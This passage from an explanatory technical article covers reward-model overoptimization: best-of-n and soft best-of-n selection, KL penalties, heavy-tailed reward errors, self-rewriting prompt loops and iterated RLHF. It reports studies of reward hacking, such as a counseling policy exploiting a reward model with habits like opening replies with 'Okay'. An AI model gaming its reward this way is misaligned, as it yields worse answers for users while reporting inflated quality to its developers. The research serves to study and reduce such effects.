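However, the penalty measures how unfamiliar a response is rather than the error in its score. Yu and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced the representations more accurately but made worse penalties, probably because they also reproduced those of unfamiliar responses accurately. The method can reduce regret, but a developer can't use the penalized score to judge how good the selected response is, because it isn't an estimate of true value. The method will also reject a brilliant answer that looks unlike the others, even if the reward model scored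 it correctly.

The right amount of caution may vary by prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) analyzes the choice between ordinary and pessimistic selection in terms of how each prompt's scores thin out near the top of their range, since a few extreme scores can largely determine which response is selected.

### Smaller n and the KL penalty

Selecting less hard doesn't require knowing which scores are unreliable. The simplest way is to draw fewer samples. In the running example, drawing 16 responses instead of 64 cuts the overestimate from 1.66 to 1.25, but it lowers the winner's true value by the same amount. Regret measured against the best of the original 64 therefore rises from 0.69 to 1.10, although it appears to fall if the winner is compared only with the best of the 16.

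With a perfect reward model, the same change lowers the winner's true value from 2.34 to 1.77, and its only benefit is that sampling takes less compute. A smaller n gives better answers only if true value falls as n grows, as in the example where 1% of scores are very noisy.

A KL penalty does something similar in reinforcement learning. Suppose true values are normal with variance V and errors are independent and normal with variance E. Under the best policy for a penalty of strength β, the average gains over the original policy are

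gain in score = (V + E)/β

gain in true value = V/β

With V and E both 1, optimizing with a penalty of strength 1 raises the average score by 2 and true value by 1. Doubling the penalty halves both gains, so the overestimate falls from 1 to 0.5. The penalty can't separate real quality from error, so it reduces both by the same fraction. Even with a perfect reward model, doubling the penalty halves the improvement.

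The penalty is more useful against large errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the true value lost by optimizing against an imperfect reward model. In this expression, an error enters through the factor

e^(error/β)

A response overrated by two points gets 7.4 times the weight it should when β is 1, and 55 times when β is 0.5. A stronger penalty (a higher β) therefore protects most against the worst overestimates, although Gao and colleagues found that in practice it did no better than stopping training early.

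A developer can choose the penalty's strength, β, before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the average true value under the best penalized policy equals a weighted average of the true values of the original policy's outputs, with each output weighted in proportion to e^(score/β). A developer can therefore estimate it for any β from the true values of a sample of those outputs. In their tests, which used the reward model's own scores, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were typically enough, but small values of β needed more.

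The estimate describes an ideal policy that real training may not reach. In experiments on summarization and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to the highest score possible at each KL divergence, while three common training algorithms fell well short. The experiments compared only scores, so they don't show which method yields the most true value.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n responses and then picks one at random, with probabilities that favor high scores:

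probability of picking a response = e^(its score/β) / sum of e^(score/β) over all n responses

This is ordinary best-of-n when β is near zero and a random choice when β is very large. As n grows, the result approaches the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, so the developer gets nearly the same behavior without training a policy.

Suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 0, the average score across all responses is 0, and reliability is one half. Their expected true values are then 1.5, 1 and 0. With β = 1, soft best-of-n picks them 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. The picked response has an average score of 2.64 and an average true value of 1.32, compared with 3 and 1.5 for ordinary best-of-n. Disappointment falls from 1.5 to 1.32, but true value falls by the same amount, so with well-behaved noise, randomizing only makes the choice worse.

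Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, reach a similar conclusion by proving limits on the regret of each method. When the reward model has no error, the limit for ordinary best-of-n is lower. The limit for soft best-of-n has an extra term,

β × log(1/p)

where p is the probability that the original language model writes a best possible response. If p is one in 1,000 and β is 0.05, the term is 0.35, on a scale where true value runs from 0 to 1. When the reward model does have errors, the limit for soft best-of-n can be lower at some values of β, because it depends less on the single largest error. These are upper limits, so a lower limit doesn't guarantee lower regret.

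Their experiment agrees with the theory. They had a 1-billion-parameter language model answer prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and another language model judged the results. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline.

### Finding where more selection starts to hurt

To set n or β well, a developer has to know where true value peaks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a method called HedgeTune. For best-of-n it works as follows:

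1. Collect responses for which both the score and the true value are known.
2. Replace each score by its percentile u, from 0 to 1.
3. For a given n, weight each response by n·u^(n−1), the density of the winner's percentile, and average the true values.
4. Find the n at which this average stops rising.

Suppose the true value of a response at percentile u is u − ½u^20. True value then rises with the score until about the 89th percentile and falls after that, down to 0.5 at the very top. The average true value of the winner is n/(n + 1) − ½n/(n + 20):

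| n | Average true value of winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 |

The peak is at n = 8. A developer who raised n to 1,000 would lose nearly all the benefit of selection.

Khalaf and colleagues call this fall in true value the winner's curse, a term they use more broadly than Smith and Winkler use "optimizer's curse." The overestimate that Smith and Winkler described can grow even while the winner's true value rises. That happens in this example between n = 1 and n = 8, where the overestimate grows from 0.02 to 0.14 if the percentile is the developer's estimate of true value.

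For soft best-of-n, the developer fixes n and lowers β as long as score and true value have a positive covariance among the responses the method picks. The best β is where that covariance reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, generates that many responses plus one, and keeps the one with the highest score. Its only setting is the average number of responses. It comes very close to the best policy under a KL penalty. When the two have the same average score percentile, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007.

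They state a theorem that true value can change direction at most once as n grows, so it can only rise, fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise. The theorem holds if true value also changes direction at most once as the score percentile rises, but not in general. If the true value at percentile u is u − u^20 + u^1000, the winner's average true value peaks at 0.64 when n is 5, falls to 0.24 when n is about 135, and climbs to 0.91 by n = 10,000. The riddle of Gao and colleagues, for which the gold score fell and later recovered, shows that single prompts can behave this way. A developer should therefore plot the whole curve rather than rely on the first turning point the algorithm finds.

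In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score misleading for only the top 5% of them. When n was about 50 or more, tuned soft best-of-n gave a true value about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, and for some of them a quarter of the labels were wrong. When true value rose and then fell as selection got harder, HedgeTune found the peak for best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, and tuned soft best-of-n reached the same peak without the later decline. When the score conflicted with true value from the start, not selecting at all worked best.

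HedgeTune reduces regret compared with a badly chosen n. Its estimate of the winner's true value can also replace the inflated score, which removes most of the disappointment. It loses little when the reward model is good, because true value then keeps rising with n and the developer can use the largest n the budget allows.

The main drawback is that this method needs a lot of true-value data. The experiment with trained reward models used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about ten million in all, each with a gold score. That is too many for human judges to grade. The calculation uses the same weights as the re-weighting described earlier, so 1,000 grades of ordinary responses are worth only about 30 at n = 64. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as the judge, or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The tuned n is then the best one for that judge, so it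 will reflect any biases the judge shares with the original reward model.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if very large errors are common enough. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. A normal distribution is light-tailed because the chance of extreme values shrinks much faster.

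*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors make the scores heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the original policy arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the original nearly all the time but occasionally produces an output with an enormous score.

Suppose the chance that a score exceeds t is 1/t³ for large t, so that scores above t average 1.5t. A policy raises the probability of scores above t to 1/t and otherwise behaves as before:

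| t | Chance of a higher score before | Chance after | Approximate gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.002 |

As t rises, the gain stays the same while the KL divergence falls toward zero. The divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability grew, and the new probability falls quickly while the logarithm rises only slowly. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, no policy could gain 1.5 points with a KL divergence below 1.125.

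When true values are light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the original also has almost the same average true value, so the whole gain of 1.5 is disappointment. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Training won't necessarily find such a policy, but the KL penalty does little to prevent that.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then true value rises without limit as the developer weakens the penalty, so a strong penalty only holds back improvement.

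The problem also arises without KL divergence. They considered a developer who accepts only outputs that score above a threshold. If errors are independent of true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of the accepted outputs returns to that of the original policy as the threshold rises. This happens because the highest scores come from very large errors, which are as likely to occur on an ordinary output as on a good one.

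They checked two open reward models for this problem. The scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. A policy that output the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain less than 0.03 points, so it would exploit the reward model very poorly. The scores for random strings were less clear, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

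If these reward models are typical, heavy tails don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely occurs because errors and true value aren't independent, so the features a reward model overrates also make outputs worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of current training methods.

A developer who does find heavy tails can cap the scores, which limits how much any error can raise them. The cap reduces disappointment and can reduce regret, but it also hides real differences among the best outputs. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Real profits are heavy-tailed, so capping the agent's rewards would remove its incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

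Another option is to replace KL divergence with a measure that reacts more strongly to large increases in probability. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tests Rényi divergences, which include KL divergence as the order-1 case. In its experiments with heavy-tailed scores, the gold score rose and then fell under a KL penalty, but followed the training score more steadily under Rényi divergences of higher order. For the three policies in the table, the order-2 divergence rises from 4.6 to 6.9 to 9.2 as the policy favors answers with rarer scores. However, such a penalty also holds back a policy that has learned to produce excellent answers the original model almost never wrote.

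## Selecting repeatedly on the same evaluation data

Developers often use the same evaluation data to make many choices. They write a new version of a prompt or program, test it on a fixed set of questions, keep it if it beats the old version, and repeat the process.

Suppose every version of a program answers half of all questions correctly, and different versions make unrelated mistakes. On 16 test questions, a version's score typically differs from its true accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. The best of four versions scores about 13 points too high on average, which is an ordinary optimizer's curse. If the developer tries four new versions in each of 20 rounds and always keeps the highest scorer so far, the final version is the best of 80, and its score is about 29 points too high.

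Those 29 points are also overfitting, because the developer has fitted the choice of version to the test questions, much as training fits parameters to data. The optimizer's curse and overfitting therefore describe the same gap here, between the selected version's performance on the test questions and on new ones. Testing on more questions reduces the gap, to about 8 points with 256.

A real loop is more complicated than one large selection because each version is a rewrite of the last winner and may keep whatever made that winner score well by chance.

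### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies such loops with small Qwen language models. A model starts with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, it receives the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new instructions. The loop scores these on a fixed set of selection items and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. Another 600 items, which the loop never uses, measure true accuracy.

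The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses before the main runs and repeated each setting with eight random seeds. The table gives averages in percentage points. "Gain" is the rise in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction, and "excess" is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

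| Model size and task | Gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | Gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 items, the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

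Selection doesn't cause all of the excess, because 16 items can happen to be easy. The 7-billion-parameter TREC runs that used a strict rule, which accepted only one rewrite across all eight seeds, still ended with an excess of 8.6 points. After subtracting the starting instruction's excess, Hu and Tang put the average overestimate in the second half of the runs at 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

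A larger selection set led to better instructions on TREC but not clearly elsewhere, since there were often few improvements to find. In separate runs that scored every rewrite on held-out items, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the instruction they would replace.

The problem persisted with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a competent starting instruction. With 16 items, the loops' apparent gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2.

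Hu and Tang also tested two published prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. With 16 validation items, GEPA's reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points and its real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. With 256 items, reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points, but GEPA's real gains were no larger because the budget allowed far fewer candidates. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions whichever validation set it used, and its real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 points with 16 items to 11.4 with 256. A small evaluation set therefore reliably inflates the score, but whether it also leads to a worse choice depends on how the developer uses the saved computation.

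### Predicting the overstatement

Hu and Tang adapt the formula for expected disappointment to predict how much an accepted rewrite's gain is overstated. The loop compares all four rewrites with the same current instruction on the same items, so any error in that instruction's score affects all four measured gains. It also adopts a rewrite only if its measured gain is positive, which increases the overstatement.

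Suppose a rewrite really lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the measured change has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The error averages zero over all such rewrites. But the loop accepts a rewrite only when the error exceeds 5, which happens 16% of the time, and in those cases the error averages 7.6.

The prediction also needs a prior for how good rewrites tend to be, which Hu and Tang took from earlier pilot runs. They then compared it with the 72 rewrites that loops accepted in their first round, when no earlier choice had used the selection items:

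| Selection items | Accepted rewrites | Predicted overstatement | Observed overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 27 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 24 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The predicted and observed figures match closely with 16 items partly because errors cancel out. For the smaller model on TREC, the prediction was 5.9 points and the observed figure was 1.9. On Banking77, they were 7.0 and 12.9. Each of these averages covers only four to six rewrites, and Hu and Tang planned the comparison after the runs had finished. They conclude that the predictive model is right on average but not calibrated for individual settings.

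### A lucky incumbent as a hidden threshold

After the first round, the instruction that a rewrite has to beat (the incumbent) has usually already been selected for its high score on the same evaluation items. That score is probably too high, so a rewrite that is only slightly better may still lose.

Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 50%, but it got 10 of the 16 items right. A rewrite needs 11 to replace it. If the rewrite's true accuracy is 55% and its answers are independent of the incumbent's, it replaces the incumbent 20% of the time. If the incumbent had scored 8, matching its true accuracy, the rewrite would have needed only 9 and succeeded 56% of the time. The incumbent's lucky score also blocks worse rewrites more often. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 45% replaces it 5% of the time instead of 26%.

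Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It would be weaker if rewrites kept the incumbent's lucky answers, because they would then have the same advantage.

Their results fit this account. With 16 items, the measured gains of rewrites accepted against an already selected incumbent were 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 points predicted by the model for fresh items. Acceptable rewrites also became rare. In the runs that scored every rewrite on held-out items, the share with a positive measured gain fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20.

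Hu and Tang could not establish that lock-in caused this pattern, or that lock-in made the loops miss any real improvements. In those late rounds, 16% of rewrites did better than the incumbent on the held-out items, far more than the 1.7% that scored better in the loop's own evaluation. But most of these gains were under 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero even with 600 items, and only 2.3% of rewrites had larger gains.

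Drawing new selection items every round would remove the incumbent's old advantage. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items per round. The loops accepted 33 rewrites instead of 16, but the final real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. When most rewrites are harmful, a hidden threshold may do more good than harm. However, this comparison used only three seeds, and the loops with new items had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

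### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If simple acceptance lets through too many bad rewrites, an obvious remedy is a rule that requires stronger evidence. Hu and Tang tested three such rules in the main study.

**A significance test** compares the rewrite with the incumbent on the items where their results differ. The rewrite passes if its lead would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so a rewrite that loses no items needs to win at least five.

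**Select-then-confirm** chooses the best rewrite on half of the selection items and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half.

**A Bayesian rule** shrinks each measured gain using a prior from pilot runs, and accepts the best rewrite if its expected true gain is positive. If errors are independent, this is the same as requiring a measured gain above

−(average true gain of rewrites) × error variance / variance of true gains

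In the pilot for the smaller model on TREC, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 8 points, the threshold is about 12 points. Evaluating on sixteen times as many items would cut that standard deviation to 2 points and the threshold to 0.7.

For single decisions on 16 fresh items, the Bayesian rule raised true accuracy by an average of 0.28 points per decision, while simple acceptance lowered it by 0.47. The Bayesian rule did better mainly because it accepted a rewrite in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for simple acceptance. More than half of the rewrites the Bayesian rule accepted were still harmful.

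None of the rules beat simple acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points lower on average (95% confidence interval −4.3 to 0.1), so any average benefit is likely to be very small. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, which could be due to chance. The significance test accepted only three rewrites in 32 runs, compared with 69 under simple acceptance, and lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of real gain in the two TREC settings. This may be because reusing the items had already made simple acceptance stricter, so a further threshold mostly blocked the large early improvements.

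Machine-learning competitions have a similar problem, because entrants submit many models for scoring on the same hidden data. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that changes only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so entrants learn little about the hidden data from small changes. They suggest this may explain why reusing test data sometimes does little harm, since people who look only for clear improvements in effect follow the same rule.

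The guarantee concerns the accuracy of the best reported score, and it needs a lot of data. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves it with a margin of

(log(k × n) / n)^(1/3)

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test items. For 80 submissions, the margin is 11 percentage points with 10,000 items and 34 points with 256. A loop with only 16 items could never meet it.

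### Measuring the real gain

You can estimate a loop's progress more accurately without changing what it accepts. Hu and Tang compared several estimates of the gain after 19 rounds in 151 runs with 16 selection items. The true gain averaged 6.2 points. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square error.

| Estimate | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | +10.8 | 15.5 |
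| Own report after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 unused items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The shrinkage estimate uses only the loop's own records. Its average error was small, but in individual settings the estimate ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. It measures how much the rewrites' scores vary within a round, so it can't detect an error that all the rewrites share.

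Testing the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items applies sample splitting to the whole loop. It takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop uses to choose instructions. This removes the average bias, but a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points, roughly the size of the average gain. Hu and Tang calculate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. The items also have to stay out of selection, which they no longer do if the developer looks at the result and goes back to an earlier instruction.

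Someone who plans to repeat a search may care more about how well the search procedure works in general than about one winner. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the procedure's performance by splitting the evaluation items in ten different ways, each time selecting a candidate on one part and scoring it on the other. The paper's guarantees assume a fixed shortlist of candidates.

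Hu and Tang's evidence comes from short instructions and tasks with definite answers, with changes proposed by models of up to 27 billion parameters. They did not test agents or programs that modify their own code. They expect a larger overstatement for agents if the quality of proposed changes varies as much as it did in their tests, because random variation between an agent's attempts would add noise.

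### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Policy training reuses a reward model's scores much as these loops reuse their selection items, and each update moves the policy toward outputs that the reward model overrates. Developers can stop partway, collect human comparisons of the policy's new outputs, and train a new reward model before they continue.

Gao and colleagues derived what this should achieve from their formula for reinforcement learning, gold score = d × (α − β × log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Divide the same distance into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. Every round then contributes (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

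gold score = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

Retraining thus adds β × d × log k to the gold score. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, a single round reaches its peak gold score of 5 at a distance of about 20. Four rounds covering the same total distance would reach a gold score of about 12.

Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the policy reaching outputs unlike the training data. Retraining offsets this loss because each new reward model learns from outputs close to the current policy's. The loss from ordinary noise is part of α, which k doesn't affect. A new reward model makes different random errors, but if they are equally large, the policy will gain just as much from them.

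The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. It can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because if each round ran to its own peak, ten rounds would reach a gold score of 50 and a hundred would reach 500. Gao and colleagues say that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds, and they left experiments with several rounds to others.

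Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed each round, but some overoptimization remained after the fourth, and most methods improved little after the third. The formula also predicts shrinking benefits, since log k rises by 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 in the second, third and fourth rounds, but many other explanations would fit such a plateau.

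Their comparison of ways to use the data is more informative. One version trained each reward model only on the newest comparisons, so each model had no more data than the first-round model and probably about as much noise. Even so, the resulting policies kept positive gold scores at KL divergences above 200, where the scores of first-round policies had fallen below zero. This fits the claim that retraining repairs the loss from unfamiliar outputs without reducing noise. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked even better, probably in part because more data reduces noise. In the formula, that would mean a higher α, so assuming a constant α may be too pessimistic for a developer who keeps the old data.

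There is less support for the assumption that distances add up. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting from the original policy every round, so only the data accumulated. When they continued from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four. However, each round lasted 6,000 training steps, long enough to pass the peak, whereas the formula describes dividing one run into shorter pieces. A better reward model may not be able to correct a policy that is already overoptimized.

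Retraining can even reinforce errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show this in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, using a simulation where the reward model is trained on accurate values for the 50 most recent outputs. The policy first moved toward the best output and then drifted away. This was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values, and a larger model often helped substantially. The policy's outputs determine the reward model's training data, so a reward model that can't be accurate everywhere may fit the current outputs at the expense of others.

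Their remedy adjusts each output's score according to how retraining is likely to change it. A falling score suggests that the reward model had overrated the output. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter language model, a version that estimated these changes from successive reward models beat ordinary retraining in 55% of comparisons, excluding ties. A version with access to the language model that labelled the reward model's training comparisons won 63%. A different language model judged the results in both cases.

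Correcting known errors may only expose others. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as a counselor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. During training, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The researchers identified 20 such habits and retrained the reward model on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 new ones that marked these habits as worse.

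The new reward model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against it, performance on a separate counseling benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing, and most of the policy's bad habits were new. They retrained only once, and the added comparisons did not come from psychologists. A language model checked replies for the known habits, and the preferred replies also had to score highly under the old reward model. The new model may therefore have inherited any errors that contributed to those high scores but were not among the known habits.
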